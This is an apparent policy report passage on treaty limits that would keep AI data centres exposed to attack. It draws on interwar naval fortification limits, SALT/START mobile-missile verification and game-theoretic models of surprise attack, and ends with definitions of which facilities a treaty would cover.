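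In its reply of 24 September, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, the United States declined to renew a concession to Japan after the rest of the settlement had collapsed, but added that it had "no present intention" of changing the fortifications in the Pacific. The Roosevelt administration kept its refusal quiet until after the November election, according to the press report *Bases in Pacific*. Another press report, *Pacific Islands*, recorded that the navy secretary, Claude Swanson, had meanwhile remarked that fortifications must be met with fortifications.

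The United States was willing to leave its islands as they were but would not promise it. Officials at the State Department meeting argued that American interests in the region were changing and that the country should stay free to act. An AI power might likewise have no plan to build bunkers and still refuse to agree to give up the option.

### What Guam and the Philippines had by 1941

Guam had fewer than 600 American marines and sailors when Japan attacked in December 1941, and it surrendered on the third day. The US Navy had built a gun battery on a hill above the harbour in the late 1910s. It abandoned the battery after the Washington conference, although Article XIX allowed it to keep and maintain the guns. Wake received coastal and anti-aircraft guns in August 1941, according to North American Forts, a reference site, but two radar sets intended for it never arrived.

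In the Philippines, the Americans still had the old island fortress of Corregidor, at the entrance to Manila Bay. At the 1936 meeting, General Stanley Embick called it "merely a refuge, a place where the flag might be kept flying" and reported the army's view that the Philippines were indefensible. Help would have had to pass Japan's mandated islands. Campbell (1942) wrote in *Japan's Mandate in the Southwestern Pacific* that the likelihood of strong Japanese bases there had prevented the United States from sending reinforcements by a direct route.

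### Whether the freeze bought peace or weakness

Samuel Eliot Morison, an American admiral and historian, blamed the naval treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless and forcing Americans to retake them with terrible losses. His argument holds only if the United States would have fortified the islands without Article XIX. It had held the Philippines for 24 years before the treaty and had done little to fortify them. It was free to build again from January 1937, yet its outposts were still weak almost five years later. The freeze probably did not cause most of this neglect, though it may have made it easier to defend in Congress.

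Goldstein and Maurer (1994), in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, make a broader criticism that is harder to dismiss. They argue that the arms-control regime kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough in the 1930s. If they are right, an agreement can do harm after its political basis has gone, because governments that have relied on it are slow to change course. In the book's foreword, Ernest May recalls an earlier history by Harold and Margaret Sprout, which praised the conference for preventing an arms race but concluded that negotiators should also settle details and police compliance. Article XIX specified places precisely but had no procedure for policing them.

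Japanese writers who had lived through the war often took the opposite view from Morison. They thought Japan had prospered under the treaties and might have avoided war if its political leaders had stood up to the admirals and generals. Dingman reports that more recent historians widely agree that the naval limits improved relations and reduced spending, and that they depended on international conditions, which were favourable in the 1920s and hostile in the 1930s. The limits probably helped preserve good relations for a time but could not replace them. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) draws on the naval historian John Jordan to argue that the treaty achieved its limited aims, and objects to judging it by its failure to prevent the Second World War.

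Fortification might not have saved the American islands. Britain was free to build up Singapore and did. But in Dingman's account, its admirals relied too heavily on that base and on capital ships to deter Japan, which contributed to their defeat in South-East Asia in 1942.

The American navy adapted to the loss of forward bases. In 1925 its chief recommended longer-range submarines, more aircraft carriers, modernised battleships and large cruisers. John Kuehn, a military historian, explains in *Agents of Innovation* (2009) that the fortification clause pushed planners towards a fleet that could cross the Pacific almost without land bases. They worked on mobile bases and floating dry docks that could follow the fleet and repair it far from home. Pearlman's 2010 review of the book accepts Kuehn's argument that the treaty left the navy stronger by 1941. Kuehn himself claims a little less, saying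 the navy had drawn up the blueprint for such a fleet but had not yet built most of its ships and systems.

Article XIX limited the American fleet's reach only while the fleet needed fixed bases near Japan. A ban on burying large data centres would give developers a similar reason to learn how to train leading models across many small sites.

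## Limits on mobile and hidden missiles

Nuclear negotiators also had to deal with mobile missiles. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to count by satellite, but an attacker then knows where to aim. Missiles on trucks or trains may survive an attack because the attacker doesn't know where they are, but a rival can't easily tell whether there are 100 of them or 300. The United States and the Soviet Union spent almost twenty years looking for rules that would let each side count the other's mobile missiles without learning where they were.

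### From a protest to a temporary ban

The Interim Agreement of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed alongside the ABM Treaty, froze the number of fixed ICBM launchers. The United States had 1,054, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618 in service or under construction. According to the commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), Washington wanted to ban mobile missiles because they were hard to verify. Moscow replied that neither side had any, so a freeze should not apply to them. It also opposed banning them in any later treaty.

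Six days before the signing, the American delegation withdrew its proposed ban and declared instead that it would consider any deployment of mobile ICBMs "inconsistent with the objectives of that Agreement". Moscow did not accept this as a commitment, so it was only a warning. The American position also conflicted with the delegation's statement earlier that month that future talks should reduce threats to the survival of each side's retaliatory forces. Mobility is one of the best ways to help a missile survive, but Washington was resisting it because mobile missiles were hard to count.

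The second round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced the SALT II treaty of June 1979. In a separate protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (*Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America*), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to deploy mobile ICBM launchers or flight-test missiles for them. The ban was to end on 31 December 1981. Under an agreed statement reproduced by the National Academies, mobile launchers would then count towards the treaty's general limits unless the parties agreed otherwise.

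Neither side ratified SALT II, although both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The protocol was to take effect with the treaty, so its ban never became legally binding. The ban would have done little to restrict the United States anyway, because its large new missile, the MX, could not have been ready by the end of 1981. President Carter had approved full-scale development of the MX eleven days before he signed the treaty.

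### Hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

Carter's plan for the MX was meant to make the missiles easy to count but hard to hit. Crews would shuttle 200 missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters, 23 for each missile. Time reported that the shelters would stand about 6,000 feet apart, so one warhead probably could not seriously damage two. To be certain of destroying all 200 missiles, the Soviet Union would have to fire at all 4,600 shelters. With 2,300 perfectly reliable warheads, it could expect to destroy only half the missiles.

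The empty shelters would have worried Soviet planners, because the United States could secretly have filled more of them. The designers therefore proposed roofs that crews could pull back all at once so that Soviet satellites could count the missiles. The satellites would also see which shelters were occupied, but crews could move the missiles again after closing the roofs, making the locations out of date without changing the count.

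The scheme also depended on limiting the attacker's weapons. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, pointed out in 1981 that without a treaty the Soviet Union could build enough weapons to neutralise the MX. The United States could respond with more missiles, more shelters or a missile defence, but at considerable cost. Each extra Soviet warhead would cancel one extra American shelter, so the two countries could have ended up in a race between warheads and shelters.

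Verification also made the MX shelter system harder to design. Some critics on the right objected to its basing, which the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* called "SALT dictated". Critics on the left thought the system destabilising and too expensive. The thesis *Arms control and the MX* argues more broadly that successive agreements let ICBMs become more capable but limited their ability to survive an attack. President Reagan abandoned the shelters in October 1981.

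### How START made mobile missiles countable

By the time the two countries signed START in July 1991, the Soviet Union had the SS-25 missile on trucks and the SS-24 on trains. Washington had again proposed a ban on mobile missiles during the negotiations but dropped it. The treaty contains no explanation. The usual strategic argument for allowing them is that a government is under less pressure to fire missiles early if it expects them to survive an attack. Washington also wanted the option of putting its own missiles on rails or roads.

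The *START Treaty* limits mobile missiles in several ways, and the *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty* sets the rules on notice (both texts are from the State Department).

| Subject | Rule for each side |
|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed mobile ICBMs | At most 1,100, within a limit of 4,900 on all ballistic missiles |
| Spares for mobile forces | At most 250 missiles and 110 launchers |
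| Restricted areas, where road-mobile launchers are based | At most 5 square kilometres and ten launchers each |
| Deployment areas, where they can move about | At most 125,000 square kilometres and one base each |
| Rail garrisons | At most seven, with up to five parking sites each |
| Display on request | Up to seven requests a year, with the display starting within 12 hours |
| Operational dispersal | No limit, but notice within 18 hours after it begins |

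No missile could carry more than ten warheads, so the limit of 1,100 warheads allowed anything from 110 large mobile missiles to 1,100 small ones. It required no immediate cuts, because neither side exceeded it when they signed, according to the official American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. Without the limits on spares, a government could have assembled a second force from stored missiles and launchers.

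The restricted areas let each side know where to point its satellites. A side could not build shelters there for more launchers than it had declared, which would have ruled out the MX scheme's 23 shelters for each missile. When one side requested a display, the other had to open the shelter roofs, move the launchers beside the shelters or halfway out of them, and keep them on view until 18 hours after the request. Each request could cover at most a tenth of a side's deployed road-mobile launchers, so seven requests in a year could cover at most 70 per cent of them.

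Outside these displays, crews could keep their launchers hidden. The treaty banned concealment that hindered satellite checks but exempted concealment at ICBM bases and in deployment areas. When a launcher moved permanently to another base, its owner had to give 24 hours' notice of the departure and name the destination. But the owner reported the launcher's positions along the way only after the launcher had arrived, giving one position for every four days it had spent outside its deployment area. A rival could use these reports to check the number of launchers but not to target one in transit.

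The treaty also let either side disperse all its mobile missiles in an emergency, with no time limit. That side could suspend inspections, displays and most notifications until the dispersal ended.

To estimate roughly how much protection this gave, suppose that each attacking warhead destroys every launcher within 4 kilometres, an area of about 50 square kilometres. One warhead could destroy ten launchers parked in a compact restricted area. If the launchers had scattered across the largest permitted deployment area, which is almost as big as England, the attacker would need about 2,500 warheads to cover it, more than half of all the ballistic missile warheads START allowed.

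### The factory gate and the submarine tunnels

Satellites would probably have missed a mobile missile that its owner had never declared, so START let each side keep permanent monitors at the other's mobile-missile factories. The best-known posting was at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled its mobile SS-25 missile. American monitors had been watching the factory's gate since 1988 under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

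Each mobile missile also had a unique identifier, which its owner reported when moving the missile between facilities. Monitors could count missiles as they left the factory, and their government could compare that total with later declarations.

A government would have needed a second, secret assembly line to build an undeclared force. START made this harder by restricting where each side could keep the large solid-fuel motors for these missiles' first stages. According to the American commentary, a single motor found in the wrong place would have been a violation. Inspectors could also visit suspect sites to check for secret assembly.

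One clause comes close to a ban on bunkers by prohibiting both sides from having underground facilities that ballistic missile submarines could enter. The Soviet Union had once started building three such tunnels, and it promised not to make them accessible to vessels of any size. According to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary, a side could have used tunnels to get around inspections of the number of warheads on each missile. Submarines could still hide at sea, so the clause did little to make them easier to destroy.

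START also required each side to give notice within five days after it began digging a new missile silo, including the silo's coordinates and the type of missile it would hold. This is a good precedent for requiring notice of excavation at data centres, but the rule did not commit either side to keeping its silos vulnerable.

### A data centre cannot move after the count

START is a weaker precedent for keeping compute exposed to attack than its many restrictions suggest. It let each side count the other's mobile launchers without making them vulnerable to attack, because a launcher can drive away after it has been counted. A data centre cannot move, so an owner who declares its location also shows a rival where to aim. A ban on concealing data centres would therefore expose them to attack unless their owners were also allowed to harden or defend them.

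The treaty is therefore a better precedent for a compromise that bans secret sites but allows bunkers. However, a rival may fear a protected AI project more than the superpowers feared each other's missiles that would survive an attack.

### What a declared dispersal area would contain

For AI, a dispersal area might be a list of campuses that a state could move its leading project between. The treaty could cap the total number of chips at those campuses and set a separate limit on spare chips in storage, as START did with spare missiles. The rival would know how much compute existed but might not know which campus was running the project.

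Software could then move between campuses as the MX missiles would have moved between shelters. Suppose the saved state a project needs to resume training takes up 16 terabytes. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second could send it to another campus in about 21 minutes. If any of 20 campuses could run the project and a rival was willing to strike only five, the rival would have a 25 per cent chance of hitting the right one. The other 19 campuses could do commercial work, whereas 22 out of every 23 MX shelters would have stood empty.

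To keep a leading AI project from escaping attack by moving, an exposure limit could restrict the number of campuses large enough to host one, or require notice before a project moved. START capped the number of launchers in each restricted area, so a large force had to use several areas. An exposure limit would instead need to set a minimum share of compute at each main site.

The parties would also have to give up anything like START's emergency dispersal. A missile force changes little during a few weeks without inspections, so a count made before a crisis remains useful, but an AI project can keep training throughout those weeks. If a rival feared that the project was near success, the pause in monitoring could alarm it more than anything else in the crisis.

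### What a display could show

Displaying compute on request would be more reliable than displaying launchers in one respect, because nobody can move a gigawatt campus or fill in a bunker in 12 hours. A state could therefore pick a site at random and expect to see any forbidden construction that its rival had left in view. Inspectors might have to enter the site to check for protected rooms underneath.

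Opening the roof would reveal much less about the computing. Satellites cannot count the chips inside racks or identify the work they are doing. Inspectors could count racks and check serial numbers, but the owner could stop a forbidden training run and delete its files within minutes of the request. Twelve hours is also enough time to drive a mobile air-defence battery away, and the owner could bring it back afterwards. A display would therefore work well for checking a ban on burial, but not a ban on defences or on particular kinds of training.

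### Why a chip plant is harder to watch than Votkinsk

Monitors at a chip plant would record serial numbers, seal shipments and follow them to declared data centres. The MIRI draft treaty would similarly track new chips from the factory. But a worker could carry an AI chip out in a pocket, while a missile needs a large vehicle to leave the factory. Plants also make far more AI chips than missile factories ever made missiles.

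If monitors missed 1 per cent of a million chips, 10,000 would be unaccounted for. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they could reach the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. A 1 per cent error under START's limit of 1,100 mobile warheads would be 11 warheads, which would hardly alter the balance between two countries with thousands.

An exposure limit could tolerate this error more easily. If each missing chip and its supporting equipment drew 1.4 kilowatts, the hidden cluster would use 14 megawatts, compared with about 1,037 at the New Carlisle campus. The cluster could not match a leading project of that size. The danger would grow if the losses continued for years or developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

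The location of chip plants creates a political problem that START's negotiators did not face. Each superpower built its missiles at home, so it could admit the other's monitors itself. American firms depend heavily on chip plants in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan would have to consent to monitoring under a treaty between two other governments, and Washington might object to Chinese officials at the plant gates. China could offer access to plants on its own soil, but that would not solve the problem in Taiwan.

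START's counting rules suggest one way to avoid arguing about software. The treaty counted every deployed launcher as containing a missile, even if the missile was away for repair, and assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. The Federation of American Scientists' commentary therefore describes a warhead under the treaty as a unit of account rather than a physical object.

An AI treaty could similarly count every data centre above a certain size as a possible site for a leading project, whatever its owner said it was used for. This would bring many ordinary businesses under the treaty. Negotiators would have to revise the size threshold as chips and training methods improved, because a smaller data centre might later be enough for work that now needs the largest campus.

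## Whether exposure makes a first strike more tempting

Unlike mobile missiles, data centres cannot be moved to escape an attack. In a crisis, two AI powers with exposed projects might therefore each worry that the other was about to strike, and one might attack first for that reason alone.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this worry famous among nuclear strategists. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he examined how a small chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side allowed for the other's fear. A government that does not want to fight may still attack if it thinks its rival expects an attack and plans to strike first. Schelling asked whether this could happen even between two rational players who understood the process.

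### Two exposed campuses

Suppose two AI powers each have their leading project on one exposed campus. In a crisis, one government believes there is a chance q that its rival is about to strike, and it can either hold or strike first. The losses below are invented. If neither side strikes, the government loses nothing. If it holds and the rival strikes, it loses 40 units, because its own project is destroyed while the rival's continues. If it strikes and the rival holds, it loses 10 through diplomatic damage and other harm. If both strike, it loses 25, which is less than 40 because the rival has lost its project too.

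The government's expected loss is therefore 40q if it holds and 10(1 − q) + 25q, or 10 + 15q, if it strikes. Striking has the smaller expected loss when q is above 0.4. In quiet times q might be 0.05, making the expected loss 2 for holding and 10.75 for striking, so exposure gives this government no reason to attack. A military crisis, or an unexplained failure in a cooling system, could give it one by pushing q above 0.4.

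| Situation | Cost of holding | Cost of striking | When striking is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both campuses exposed, no retaliation | 40q | 10 + 15q | q above 0.4 |
| Both campuses hardened | 15q | 20 + 5q | Never |
| Both exposed, and retaliation costs the striker 20 | 40q | 30 + 15q | Never |
| Both exposed, with a 25 per cent chance of that retaliation | 40q | 15 + 15q | q above 0.6 |

In the hardened case, a rival's strike does only 15 units of harm. A side loses 20 by striking if the rival holds back and 25 if both strike, because attacking a bunker takes more effort and achieves less. This supports Mazarr's preference for protecting the sites, but it assumes that both bunkers are finished. An unfinished bunker gives the rival a separate incentive to attack before the work is complete.

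Retaliation can make a first strike less tempting, just as hardening can, and it doesn't have to involve AI or data centres. With these numbers, the incentive to strike first disappears if the striker loses at least 15 units to any response, or if it thinks a 20-unit loss is at least 75 per cent likely.

### How the fear multiplies

The multiplier appears when each government is unsure how much the other would lose by striking. Let c be a government's loss if it strikes and its rival does not, and suppose the loss rises by 15 if both strike. Striking is then the better choice when c is less than 25q, where q is the chance that the rival strikes. Each government knows that its own c is 10 but thinks the other's is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 30. Each also sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will strike whatever happens, through aggression or by mistake.

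If the reasoning stopped there, q would be 0.1. But a rival that also believed 0.1 would strike if its c was below 2.5, and allowing for that raises q to 0.175. A rival that believed 0.175 would strike if its c was below about 4.4, which raises q to 0.23. Further rounds raise q until it levels off at 0.4, where our government is exactly indifferent between holding and striking. Had the initial chance been 12 per cent instead of 10, q would have reached 0.45 and the government would have struck, starting a war. That difference of two percentage points is perhaps within the error of any intelligence estimate.

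A reliable threat of retaliation stops this process at the start. If it adds 20 to what everyone would lose by striking, even the boldest rival would strike out of fear only if it saw at least an 80 per cent chance of attack, so the initial 10 per cent does not rise.

### Keeping the means of retaliation out of reach

Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wrote that perhaps the most important requirement was "a force that can survive". He thought it would help against pre-emptive attacks, accidents and false alarms. For an AI power, the force that must survive is the missiles, submarines and hackers that could respond to an attack on a data centre, while the data centre itself can remain exposed.

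Destroying a campus, unlike destroying a missile silo, leaves the victim's weapons intact and the attacker's own campus open to attack. If the victim could always wreck that campus in return, a government that struck first would lose 25, even if its rival had planned to hold. A government that held would lose 25q, because it could respond in the same way if attacked. Striking first would therefore never lead to a smaller loss, except for a country so far behind that it would welcome the loss of both projects.

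This protection weakens if armed forces run cyber weapons or command systems on the exposed campus. An attack on the AI project would then also reduce the victim's ability to retaliate, and might look like the start of a nuclear war. An exposure limit should therefore let each side protect the computing that its retaliatory forces need. It should probably also require each side to keep that computing away from the campus, so that neither could mistake an attack on the project for an attack on its deterrent.

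Limits on the number of sites need similar care. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, pointed out that concern about surprise attack can be a reason to allow more missiles rather than fewer, because deterrence depends on how many would survive a first strike. For example, if each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile, a side with 40 can expect to keep 20 after an equal rival attacks, while a side with 10 can expect to keep only 5. The lower cap may leave too few missiles to deter an attack.

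Requiring each leading project to stay on a single campus could also make a first strike more tempting. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of disabling any one campus would have the same chance of stopping the project. If the project could run on any of four campuses, the attacker would have to disable all of them, and the chance of that is 66 per cent (0.9⁴) if the outcomes are independent. Negotiators who worried more about sudden attacks than about racing might prefer to allow four campuses.

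### What makes a strike cheap

The example assigned a penalty of 10 to striking a rival that holds, but leaders might expect a smaller one. A data centre has few workers for its size, so a strike might kill few people. An attacker may be able to hide its part in a cyberattack, and a well-chosen attack could stop a project within hours. Leaders may also tell themselves that they are destroying property rather than starting a war.

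It is hard to predict whether the victim would see it that way. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) ran games about cyberattacks that varied in how many people died and how certain the players could be about who was responsible. In one, hackers breached the Hoover Dam and killed thousands, and intelligence agencies were highly confident that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had done it. In another, the agencies had low confidence in their attribution but judged that China wanted to distract the United States from a likely invasion of Taiwan. Players gave mixed answers when asked whether their country was at war. CSIS ran only a few games and did not separate the effect of deaths from that of attribution. Still, an attacker that killed nobody might reasonably hope for a mild response, though it could not rely on one.

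Slow attribution would add to that hope. In seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026, China stirred up American grievances about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart, which made it hard to choose a response in time for it to help. As the last line of the table shows, retaliation no longer removes the incentive to strike if the attacker thinks it unlikely. Deniable weapons can also raise q, because a government that knows its rival could secretly damage a cooling system has reason to suspect sabotage whenever one fails.

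However, some of the most deniable methods are poorly suited to a crisis. Corrupted training data may take weeks to spoil a model, and the rival can still launch its own attack meanwhile. Hidden code in a site's power controls could work in minutes, but the next software update might remove it, so whoever planted it would have a reason to use it before then. A ban on bunkers would not reduce this pressure to attack early.

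Calling the target "only property" could also lead an attacker to misjudge the response. The same campus may serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces, and the victim may regard its best AI project as essential to national survival. If the attacker expects retaliation to inflict 5 units of damage when the victim would inflict 20, it will strike in some crises where an accurate estimate would have deterred it. Governments could reduce this risk by saying beforehand how they would respond to attacks on data centres. That would work better for missile strikes than for attacks they could not trace.

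### Building far from cities

The remote sites that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would spare civilians. But if those sites make an attack less shocking, and so reduce the losses from striking by 5 units, the threshold in the example falls from q = 0.4 to q = 0.2. The lives saved at home do not offset this fall, because the rival's attack would have killed those people whether or not their own government also struck.

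Whether moving a campus from an urban site to a remote one reduces total expected deaths depends mostly on the chance of a wider war. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people at the urban site and 10 at the remote one, and that the move raises the chance of an attack from 1 to 5 per cent. Expected deaths at the site fall from 10 to 0.5. But if a wider war would kill a million people, and an attack on the urban site has a 10 per cent chance of starting one, the urban site accounts for another 1,000 expected deaths (0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000). Because an attack on the remote site is five times as likely, moving there reduces total expected deaths only if such an attack has less than about a 2 per cent chance of starting that war.

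Siting a project away from cities clearly helps if the attacker would strike anyway, but it may do harm if only the prospect of killing civilians deterred the attacker. Nobody knows how likely each case is. A government could preserve that deterrent by leaving its leading project in a city, but it would be using the residents as a human shield.

Clearer rules about when force is justified might raise the barrier to an attack without putting anyone in its way. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a threat of force against a state that has violated well-defined safety and security standards. He also wants a range of responses, each with a specified trigger. A state that followed the rules would have less reason to expect an attack, so q should be lower than under an open-ended threat against any project that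 seems too successful.

### Models and games of the AI rivalry

The two-campus example assumes that governments prefer peace if they can trust each other. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) instead treats the rivalry between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by turning on the other, whatever the other does. In this game, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

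Suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. A country then does better by sabotaging whatever its rival does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperative rival and 1 instead of 0 against a saboteur. Even perfect trust would therefore not prevent sabotage. In the two-campus example, by contrast, a government would hold if it were certain its rival would.

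Which game is more realistic probably depends on the weapon. Easy, deniable sabotage fits the Prisoner's Dilemma fairly well, because a state may gain from it however peaceful its rival is. A missile attack on a nuclear power's territory would hurt the attacker even if it succeeded, so fear is a more plausible motive than gain. An exposure limit mainly preserves the option of a physical attack, so the two-campus example is the better guide to its effect on crises. Root's game explains why a great deal of low-level sabotage might continue despite the limit.

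Root then adds weapons that arise from sudden AI breakthroughs, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and reports that each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play lets players punish each other for cheating, but RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* suggests a reason why punishment might fail in this case. In its model, two states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, and each can comply with an agreement on restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. As AGI seems to get closer, the states have less time left to punish cheating.

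With the payoffs above, a player who cheats gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in every later one. Players therefore gain by cheating once they expect less than half a round to remain on average. A round lasts as long as it takes to catch a cheat and respond. If that takes a year, restraint breaks down when AGI seems less than about six months away. Exposed sites could help preserve restraint for longer by allowing a faster response, since a missile takes effect sooner than trade sanctions. But each side would have to stay ready to launch the same attack that the other fears in a crisis.

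In Root's last model, cooperation could become easier because both countries face risks from misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that do not do what their makers intend. If a lone saboteur expected to lose 2 units from these dangers, its payoff would fall from 4 to 2, and it would do better to cooperate with a cooperative rival. In RAND's model of restraint, a state that would share in a catastrophe has a reason not to cause it, but cheating meant only to reach AGI first still has to be detected and punished.

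People may behave differently from the players in mathematical models. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors in the AI race would use cyberattacks, military force or other preventive measures to slow a rival. It is meant to show how beliefs about the speed and direction of AI development affect the risks players accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND offers initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. Researchers can use these to decide what to look for, but not to establish how likely an attack is. To test an exposure limit, they could give several groups the same crisis and tell only half of them that the main AI sites were in bunkers.

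In an earlier RAND exercise, the players who thought reaching AGI first would bring an advantage wanted a response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow, but they give officials a chance to ask whether a reported attack was really an equipment failure, such as a broken pump.

### If nuclear deterrence survives

In the two-campus example, the 40-unit loss includes the danger of facing a rival that is the only one with advanced AI. That danger is smaller if nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, as James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He points to North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

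Fearon considers several ways in which AI might overturn this. Hackers might disable a country's nuclear command system, but the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. An AI system could not predict a plan of attack that a general had chosen by tossing a coin in private. If sensors made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea he credits to Andrew Lim. He admits he has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash a country's leaders.

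If he is right, a government has less to lose by holding. Suppose the harm from a rival's strike falls from 40 units to 25, because nuclear weapons would still protect the country while it rebuilt its project. The loss from holding would then be at most 25q, compared with 10 + 15q for striking, so striking first would not reduce the loss at any value of q.

Fearon doubts that a government would coolly plan a disarming nuclear attack, even if AI improved its chances somewhat. He thinks the greater risk is "reciprocal fears" in an intense crisis or at the start of a war. He proposes making retaliatory forces more robust, much as Schelling advised before AI was a concern.

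The crisis could still be very dangerous. Fearon compares a pre-nuclear war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Bombing a data centre would be such a bid. The victim would care intensely about an attack on its own territory. An attacker convinced that the rival's AI threatened its survival might care just as much, and neither side would have an obvious stopping point.

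That conviction could arise without any hostile act by the rival. On RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger warned of "self-induced fears" about the consequences of AGI. Because these fears concern the future, a rival can do little to disprove them. They would make holding back in a crisis seem worse, even if Fearon's account of nuclear deterrence is correct.

An exposure limit works as its supporters intend only if retaliation is neither too weak nor too strong. With the original values, retaliation must do at least 15 units of harm to the attacker to prevent attacks made in panic. If a rival's project would do 50 units of expected harm, as in the earlier example of the closing window, striking it is worthwhile only if retaliation would do less than 40 units of harm. The threat to strike therefore depends on the attacker expecting something much milder than nuclear retaliation,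 such as the loss of its own campus.

Fearon's argument would lower that upper limit. If nuclear weapons kept the country safe and reduced the expected harm from the rival's project to 25 units, retaliation worth more than 15 units would deter even a strike against that project. Exposed sites would then be less likely to provoke a war, but their exposure would also restrain their owners less.

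## Which facilities and which kinds of protection would be covered

Before two governments could promise to leave their main AI sites exposed to attack, they would have to agree on which sites were covered and what counted as protection. They could define a covered site by its electrical power, its computing capacity, its use, or its owner and military role. Hypothetical thresholds show which sites each definition would cover and how a state could avoid coverage by building just below the threshold.

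### Four ways to draw the line

Suppose a treaty covers every AI data centre with at least 100 megawatts of power. This threshold would cover all the largest campuses, and outsiders could roughly check it from satellite images of the cooling plant. But the treaty would have to specify whether it counts power for the whole site or only for the chips. A data centre's total power is higher than that of its computing equipment, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out. If cooling and other equipment added 30 per cent, a site with 80 megawatts of chips would draw 104 megawatts altogether, so the treaty would cover it only if it counted total power.

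A power threshold would also allow more compute at a site with American chips than at one with Chinese chips. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* work out to about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 476 at Huawei's Horinger campus. With 99 megawatts, an American site could hold about 116,000 H100-equivalents and a Chinese one about 47,000. The amount of compute that fits under a fixed power threshold also grows each year. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. At those rates, compute per megawatt at the largest sites doubles about every 23 months.

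A line at 100,000 H100-equivalents would be a more direct measure of what rivals fear, but harder for outsiders to check. Horinger fell on different sides of the two lines in August 2026, when it had 170 megawatts but only 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected it to cross the computing line that December. A fixed computing line would also cover more sites every year. In September 2024, the largest single site had 100,000 H100-equivalents. By July 2026, the largest had about 1.1 million, and more than 20 sites in Epoch AI's data were over 100,000. Negotiators could set the line at a tenth of the largest site's computing capacity so that it rose automatically, although better training methods would be a reason to lower it.

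The obvious way to evade a compute threshold is to divide the work among sites that each fall below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting up cash deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Scher and colleagues try to prevent it in the MIRI draft treaty by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if the chips work together over a network. An exposure limit could combine sites in a similar way, with a threshold about 6,000 times higher than the draft's 16 H100-equivalents.

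A definition based on use would cover sites that train leading models and exempt those that serve customers. This would suit Hendrycks and colleagues, who want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services. However, the same chips can do both jobs, and a site can switch between them without any visible change. Running models is also becoming part of training them. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, much of the compute in a very large project will probably go towards generating synthetic data and having the model practise tasks. A state could bury a site that did this work and claim that the site was serving customers.

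The fourth definition would cover sites that a government or its armed forces own or rely on. This would miss most of the American AI industry, which is private, so the US government could avoid the limit by leaving the leading project to a company. Ownership also doesn't reliably show who uses a site. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and Cursor use them too.

### Hard cases

In the table, the first two cases and the site abroad all train leading models for private companies. The mine serves ordinary business customers.

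| Case | Power: 100 MW for AI chips at one site | Capacity: 100,000 H100-equivalents, adding linked sites | Use: trains leading models | Government ownership or military role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 900-megawatt campus | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Ten linked 80-megawatt sites | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A 20-megawatt commercial data centre in a disused mine | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
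| A buried 5-megawatt cluster used for military command | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A 500-megawatt site on an ally's soil | Only if the treaty applies abroad | Only if the treaty applies abroad | Only if the treaty applies abroad | Not covered |
| A chip factory | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, if private |
| A power station that feeds a covered site | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, if private |

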